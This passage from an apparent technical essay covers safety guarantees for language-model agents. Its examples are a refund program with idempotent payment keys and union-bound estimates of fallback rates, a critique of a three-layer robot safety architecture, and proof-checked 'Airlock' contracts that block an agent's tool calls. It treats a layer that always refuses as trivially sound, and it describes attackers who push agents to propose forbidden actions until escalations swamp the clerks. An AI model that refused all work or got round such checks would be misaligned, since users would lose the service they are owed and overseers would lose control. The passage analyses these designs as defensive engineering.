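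The programmer should derive the key from the complaint, as in the pseudocode above, and the clerk's payment form should use the same key. If the program made a new key for each model reply, a second reply would cause a second payment. The program should also record the amount on the receipt rather than the amount it requested. If the lost payment was for 45 dollars and the model proposes 40 on the next attempt, the bank returns the receipt for 45 under the rule above, and recording 40 would make the program's accounts wrong.

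A declared failure therefore needs two versions, "nothing happened" and "something may have happened". After the second, the program must determine what happened before anyone acts on the complaint again.

Zheng and Yang tested CONTINUITY with 2,560 attacks, covering 32 types of fault in each of four areas of business, with 20 variations of each combination. None caused a harmful effect. All 700 ordinary tasks finished, and the system escalated all 200 ambiguous ones. When they removed the protection against replays, 8 of the 128 combinations of fault and area became exploitable again. These tests check whether the code follows its own rules. They didn't involve a language model, and Zheng and Yang designed the faults themselves. They also kept the record of keys in memory, where the system can't record a key without carrying out the action, or carry out the action without recording the key.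 A real payment provider can crash between the two steps, so a shop has to check what its own provider guarantees.

### Chains of calls

An agent may call a model dozens of times for one task. The whole chain stays sound if every layer returns either a valid result or a declared failure, and every caller handles both. A caller that receives a failure can try another way, or clean up and report failure to its own caller. Sekerinski gives the example of a program that reads one file and writes another. If writing fails halfway, the program deletes the partial file before passing the error to its caller, so the caller never receives a partial result.

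A fallback causes trouble when it hides a step's failure. Suppose the refund program first has the model classify the complaint, and falls back on "damaged item" if it gets no valid answer. A complaint about late delivery then reaches the next step with a well-formed but false label. The model proposes a refund for damage, the amount passes validation, and nothing in the result shows that the label was a default. CONTINUITY prevents this by publishing a step's guarantees only when the step succeeds, so a later step that needs those guarantees can't run without them.

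Soundness says nothing about how often a chain finishes. For that we need probabilities. Let Fᵢ be the event that call i ends in its fallback. The probability that at least one call does so is at most the sum:

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F₃₀) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F₃₀)

If each of 30 calls falls back at most 0.5% of the time, at most 15% of runs contain a fallback. This bound doesn't require the calls to be independent. If they were independent and each fell back exactly 0.5% of the time, the figure would be 14.0%. If the same few difficult complaints made every call fall back, the figure could be as low as 0.5%. For this bound alone to guarantee that at most 1% of runs contain a fallback, each call would have to fall back less than about 0.03% of the time.

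Some fallbacks let the run continue. For example, a refund doesn't require a delivery estimate, so the program can mark the estimate step as optional and continue without it. The same sum applies to false acceptances. If each call accepts a wrong reply at most 0.1% of the time, up to 3% of runs contain at least one accepted wrong reply, with no declared failure to reveal it.

### Does every agent need three layers?

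Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make a much stronger claim about how to combine checks. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, bring water if a resident needs it, and not disturb anyone at rest. They divide its safety into three layers, each with its own contract and fallback:

| Layer | What it checks | Fallback |
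|---|---|---|
| User | whether the plan fits the instructions and policies | ask for clarification, or refuse |
| Operational | whether the robot is certified for the situation its sensors report | restrict the plan, or hand over to a person |
| Functional | whether the movement itself stays safe | correct the movement, or stop |

Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers. The failure probabilities sum to 0.23, so all three layers succeed with probability at least 0.77. This calculation is correct and uses the same union bound as the one for the 30 calls.

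Their refinements are less reliable. One adds back the probability that two layers fail together, which gives 0.83. They present this as a better lower bound, but it is an upper bound, and their own exact calculation gives a smaller number, 0.826. Another exact formula, which multiplies each layer's success probability given that the earlier layers succeeded, gives 0.857. Two exact formulas for the same probability must agree, so the example's inputs are inconsistent. One input is a 2% probability that any two layers fail together, but the numbers in the product imply 4.3% for the user and operational layers.

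The paper's title claims that three layers are necessary. The argument depends on when each kind of information becomes available. The instructions are available before the robot observes anything, the state of the world only after it has looked, and the movement only once it is moving. The paper concludes that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages either leaves something unchecked or "implicitly" rebuilds the three stages inside one component.

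That last clause weakens the claim considerably. A single program that runs three checks at the right moments now counts as a three-layer system, so it can't serve as a counterexample. The remaining points, that a check has to wait for the information it needs and that separate stages are easier to audit, are sensible, but they don't determine how many components to build.

The argument also assumes that things can go wrong during movement even when the plan and the situation are fine. The refund program doesn't move. It needs the order record to apply its limits, and it needs to recheck them when the money leaves, but I see no natural third stage. Calling a lost connection to the bank a failure of movement would stretch the definition a long way. The scheme also requires the policy check to come before any observation, which the shop can't do because whether a refund fits the policy depends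 on what the customer paid.

Bensalem and colleagues dismiss worst-case checks before a movement as too conservative for practical use. But Thumm and colleagues run such a check before each short step, and demonstrated their method on a robot arm working near people. The water-tank shield also plans for the worst case and still leaves the agent free to choose at most water levels.

### The objection that refusing is always sound

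Bensalem and colleagues concede that a layer could be certifiably safe by blocking every action. The worst-case proof has the same weakness, because a refund layer that always returns a declared failure is sound.

The objection is right, and the remedy is to state progress as a separate guarantee. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) do this in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* for agents that work for other people. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call respects the agreed clauses. A program called the Airlock checks the proof. If the proof fails, the Airlock blocks the call and returns the reason so the agent can try again. They prove that the clauses hold at every moment, even for a malicious agent, a guarantee they call commitment. A separate guarantee, completion, concerns how the contract ends.

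In their example, a travel agency's agent must book three hotel nights and obtain a visa on a travel budget of 2,000 euros. The Airlock also holds the agency's fee of 300 euros. If the agent proves it has done the job, the Airlock pays the fee without needing the family's approval. The fallback is to return the fee to the family if the authorities refuse the visa or 30 days pass, and this works however badly the agent behaves.

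The fallback guarantees that the contract will end, but not that the family will get a holiday. An agent can do nothing for 30 days without breaching the contract, and the family then gets its 300 euros back but no trip. The fallback also protects only what the contract mentions. If the visa application fails after the agent has booked the hotel, the family gets its fee back, but the contract doesn't require anyone to cancel the rooms.

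For the refund program, the separate guarantees could look like this:

| Guarantee | What it depends on | Would a layer that always refuses meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the limits | the validator, the order record and the payment code | yes |
| Every complaint gets an amount or a declared failure within three minutes | the retry budget and the time limits | yes |
| At most 2% of complaints go to a clerk | the model doing as well as it did in recent measurements | no |
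| Clerks answer within two days | enough clerks for that 2% | no, they would be overwhelmed |

Like the 14-day promise, the three-minute guarantee is a safety property that the shop can prove without trusting the model. The 2% figure is a forecast, and an attacker can invalidate it by making the agent propose one forbidden action after another, as Zheng and Yang acknowledge for their own system. The shop should therefore monitor that rate and trigger an alarm when it rises. If next month's model fails three times as often, the clerks will fall behind, but no customer will receive 4,500 dollars.
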